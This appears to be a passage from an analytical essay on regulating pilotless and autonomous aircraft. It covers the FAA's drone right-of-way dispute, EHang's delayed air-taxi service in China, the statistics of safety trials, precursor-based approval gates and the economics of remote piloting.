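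Pilots object mainly to the proposed right-of-way rule. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to give way to a drone, though not near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The drone industry has good reason to want the rule, because drones can detect a broadcast cheaply but need radar or cameras to find an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. But the pilot of an old two-seater would struggle to see a small drone in time to avoid it. The rule would move part of the risk, and the cost of equipment, onto people who gain nothing from the drone's flight.

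The FAA reopened comments on this provision in January. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, later found gaps in the agency's planning for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. On 31 July the FAA's outgoing deputy administrator, Chris Rocheleau, told a drone industry meeting that the agency was being "nudged" to embrace "more risk" (Daleo, 2026, *Departing FAA Leader Says Agency Is Being ‘Nudged’ to Embrace Risk*).

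Rocheleau's remark was about drones and does not show that the FAA has relaxed its standards for airliners. More risk can also be reasonable when a drone carries only a parcel and replaces a van or a helicopter. The right-of-way dispute shows why it matters who bears that risk. An operator may accept losing more of its own drones, but it should not be able to expose nearby pilots to more collisions.

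### EHang in China

China has gone furthest with pilotless passenger flight. EHang, based in Guangzhou, makes the EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft that flies with no pilot on board. It has 16 rotors and a range of about 30 km. The Chinese regulator has certified the design, its production and the individual aircraft. In March 2025 the regulator gave an operating certificate to Hey Airlines, EHang's joint venture with the city of Hefei.

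The venture still cannot sell tickets to the public. It flies invited customers and journalists on a fixed sightseeing loop from a park in Hefei, according to 大皖新闻's *活力中国调研行|科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Jiang Chuanjin, who handles the venture's government and legal affairs, said that an airworthiness certificate shows that the product meets its design targets, but that safe operation also depends on people, surroundings and management. With no earlier service to copy, the company had to work out its own training, insurance, maintenance and emergency plans, and wanted a trial period to test them.

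In late June 2026, a light sport aircraft with a pilot aboard had a serious accident in China. EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, said that regulators then became more cautious and delayed the approval for Hefei, although the accident had no direct connection with EHang. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) reports that the company withdrew its revenue forecast of 600 million yuan for the year and could not say when ticket sales would start. *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (财新网, 2026), from the business news outlet Caixin, describes slower approvals across China's low-altitude industry.

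EHang's safety record is harder to interpret than its certificates. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) reports nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, which the company describes as safe. If none of them ended in an accident, the true accident rate is probably below one in 33,000 flights, or one in about 5,600 hours if each flight lasts ten minutes. US light aircraft have a fatal accident about every 164,000 hours, so even an accident-free record would not rule out a fatal accident rate nearly 30 times higher.

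Figures for the passenger trials are smaller and do not match well. The Chinese news report in August gave just over 3,000 flights for Hefei and Guangzhou together. In September an EHang executive gave over 5,000 for Hefei alone (闫, 2026, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*). Perhaps the two counts included different kinds of flight. Even 5,000 passenger flights without an accident would rule out only accident rates above about one in 1,700 flights.

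EHang has looked for customers abroad during what Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls an "indefinite regulatory stall at home". EHang (2026) reports trials with regulators in Thailand and Hong Kong, and the company offers other countries a "Fast Track" programme that it hopes will cut the path to service from years to months. A regulator elsewhere can reasonably reuse Chinese test evidence if it sees the underlying records. If it sees only the certificates, it is relying on the judgement of the Chinese regulator, which has not yet allowed ticket sales.

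EHang's experience also shows why the decision to build an air taxi without a pilot is hard to reverse. A company with a piloted version could have kept flying while officials deliberated. EHang instead turned to drone displays, firefighting aircraft and cargo, and lost 128 million yuan in the second quarter. A company in that position has a strong incentive to press for permission.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of haste

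Delay can kill people too. Suppose a fleet of small aircraft flies a million hours a year and has ten fatal accidents, somewhat worse than the US rate for light aircraft. An automatic system would prevent 40% of them but cause some new ones. If the new accidents amount to 10% of the old total, the fleet has

10 − 4 + 1 = 7

fatal accidents a year, so the system prevents three. If they amount to 60%, it has

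10 − 4 + 6 = 12,

two more than before. Each year of delay costs three fatal accidents if the system is good, and each year of use costs two if it is bad.

A 50,000-hour trial would reveal little about whether a system is the good one or the bad one. The good system would have 0.35 fatal accidents on average in that time, and the bad one 0.6. The chance of having none would be about 70% for the good system and 55% for the bad one. A regulator who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 56% confident that the system is good after a trial without a fatal accident. A single fatal crash would fill the news for weeks, but it should only lower the regulator's confidence from 50% to 43%.

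On these figures, neither result should change the decision. The good system prevents three accidents and the bad one causes two more, so using the system reduces deaths on average whenever the chance that it is good exceeds 40%. Two fatal crashes would lower that chance to about 30%, but even the bad system has only a 12% chance of two or more crashes. Telling the systems apart by fatal accidents alone, with about a 5% risk of error either way, would take roughly four million flight hours, or four years of flying by the whole fleet.

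This is a fairly good argument for moving quickly on functions that a pilot can switch off, but a weaker one for the larger steps. The average counts all deaths equally, although a pilot who chose to fly has accepted a risk that a family living under the flight path has not. The 50% starting figure is also a guess, and would most likely come from people selling the system. A hidden fault could cause several accidents in a week, before anyone understood the cause.

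Starting small limits these dangers. If the system were bad, a trial on a twentieth of the fleet would cause one extra accident every ten years on average. The trial would be useful for the data it records on everything less serious than a fatal crash.

### Which measures can serve as gates

A stage gate is a condition that a company must meet before the next, riskier step. Fatal accidents are too rare to use for this, so the condition has to be based on more frequent events that precede them. Suppose that one in every 1,000 dangerous errors by the system would end in a fatal accident, and that a safety pilot or a monitor records every error. In 50,000 hours the good system would make about 50 such errors and the bad one about 300, a large enough difference to tell them apart.

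The method works only if the one-in-1,000 figure is the same for both systems. If the bad system made errors as often as the good one, but each error was six times as likely to kill, the trial would record 50 errors for each. A gate should therefore consider how close each error came to disaster as well as the number of errors.

Counts of near misses can warn of some accidents but not others. Between October 2021 and December 2024, according to the NTSB, helicopters and airliners near Washington's Reagan National Airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on these data before a regional jet and a helicopter collided there in January 2025. Crews on earlier flights had also met the faults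 behind the Air France 447 and Lion Air crashes and survived. But investigators of the Qantas dives found no earlier case in 28 million hours, so no count of near misses would have predicted them.

Some frequent events have little to do with the worst accidents. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery took a low rate of minor injuries as a sign of safety before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. In aviation, tail strikes are common but are a poor guide to the risk of a mid-air collision, so the risk of each kind of accident has to be judged from its own precursor.

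- Near misses with other aircraft predict collisions best, particularly when the auditor compares them with those of piloted aircraft on the same routes. They should come from radar or onboard recordings. A count of voluntary reports rises when people become more honest.
- Interventions by a safety pilot are the best guide to what would happen without one, if engineers replay each in a simulator to see how the flight would have ended. The raw number misleads, because a nervous pilot steps in early and a company can tell its pilots to hold back.
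- Monitor activations show how often the complex software goes wrong. They predict accidents only together with a separate estimate of how many errors the monitor misses.
- Lost links, and the automatic landings that follow them, can be tested on purpose, so a company need not wait for them.

A rise in accident precursors should always delay the next stage, but a low count justifies only a modest step forward, because the next accident may have a cause that nobody was counting. Small cargo aircraft can provide better evidence, because they can crash without killing anyone, so regulators can use the crashes themselves as a measure.

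| Step | Gate | What passing would show, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The safety pilot leaves a cargo aircraft | 300,000 hours with no intervention that prevented a crash | Fewer than one crash in 100,000 hours without the pilot |
| Passengers board a pilotless small aircraft | 500,000 uncrewed hours without a crash | Fewer than one in about 167,000 hours, close to the fatal accident rate of US light aircraft |
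| Airline passengers board without a pilot | 33 million uncrewed hours without a crash | Fewer than one in 11 million hours, about the airline rate |

A fleet of 100 aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year each would pass the first gate in three years, the second in five and the airline gate in 330. A cargo fleet can therefore supply good evidence for air taxis that need only be as safe as light aircraft, but airliners would still depend mostly on design analysis, as the billion-hour target for equipment does. The evidence also transfers only partly, since half a million hours in a Caravan reveal little about an air taxi's rotors.

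The delay in Hefei shows a different kind of gate. Approval there seems to have been held up by an accident to an unrelated aircraft with a pilot aboard, so EHang could not have avoided the delay by flying well. Gates that a regulator publishes in advance would protect companies as well as passengers.

### What the economics favour

A pilot's wages matter most in a small aircraft. As an invented example, suppose that each flight hour costs $150 for a cargo pilot, $50 for the automation when spread over the aircraft's life, and $30 for the command link and control room.

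| Arrangement | Pilot | Equipment | Link and control room | Total per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot aboard, no new automation | $150 | $0 | $0 | $150 |
| Pilot aboard, supervising the automation | $150 | $50 | $0 | $200 |
| One remote pilot per aircraft | $150 | $50 | $30 | $230 |
| One remote pilot per three aircraft | $50 | $50 | $30 | $130 |
| One remote pilot per ten aircraft | $15 | $50 | $30 | $95 |

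Moving the pilot to the ground saves no money by itself. The company breaks even only when each remote pilot oversees more than two aircraft, which may be why Wisk considers a ratio of one pilot to three aircraft essential. Going from three aircraft to ten nearly triples the saving, from $20 an hour to $55, but at ten, about a fifth of requests for help would arrive while the pilot was busy with another.

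A remote pilot can safely handle more aircraft if each one needs help less often, which requires more onboard automation. Financial incentives therefore push remote piloting towards onboard autonomy. An older Law Gazette article on air taxis describes the expected path from a pilot at a desk, to a pilot handling several aircraft, to one needed only in emergencies. Removing the last person able to intervene would save at most another $45 an hour and require much more reliable equipment, so many firms may reasonably keep that person.

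Incentives are worst in the supervised stage, which firms will want to cut short although it produces most of the evidence about what the pilot was preventing. Reliable Robotics' plan to begin with a pilot in the cockpit adds $50 an hour and removes no cost, so the 300,000 hours in the first gate would cost $15 million. Better safety would recover only part of that. If a fatal accident costs the operator and its insurer $5 million and happens once in 100,000 hours, the good system, which prevents three in ten, saves $15 an hour.

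Private owners who buy an aircraft with Autoland often fly it themselves and carry their families in it, so they will pay for the equipment even though it saves no wages. That probably explains why emergency functions reached private aircraft before cargo fleets.

In an air taxi with four passengers, a pilot at $150 an hour costs each passenger $37.50 an hour and takes up a seat. Two airline pilots who together cost $400 an hour add less than $3 an hour for each of 150 passengers. The pressure to remove pilots is strongest in air taxis, where there is the least evidence, and weak in short-haul airliners. On long flights, airlines also pay for relief crews, so they have more reason to want only one pilot during cruise.

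Regulation can change these incentives. After an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment, and airlines installed it even though it did not replace any crew members.
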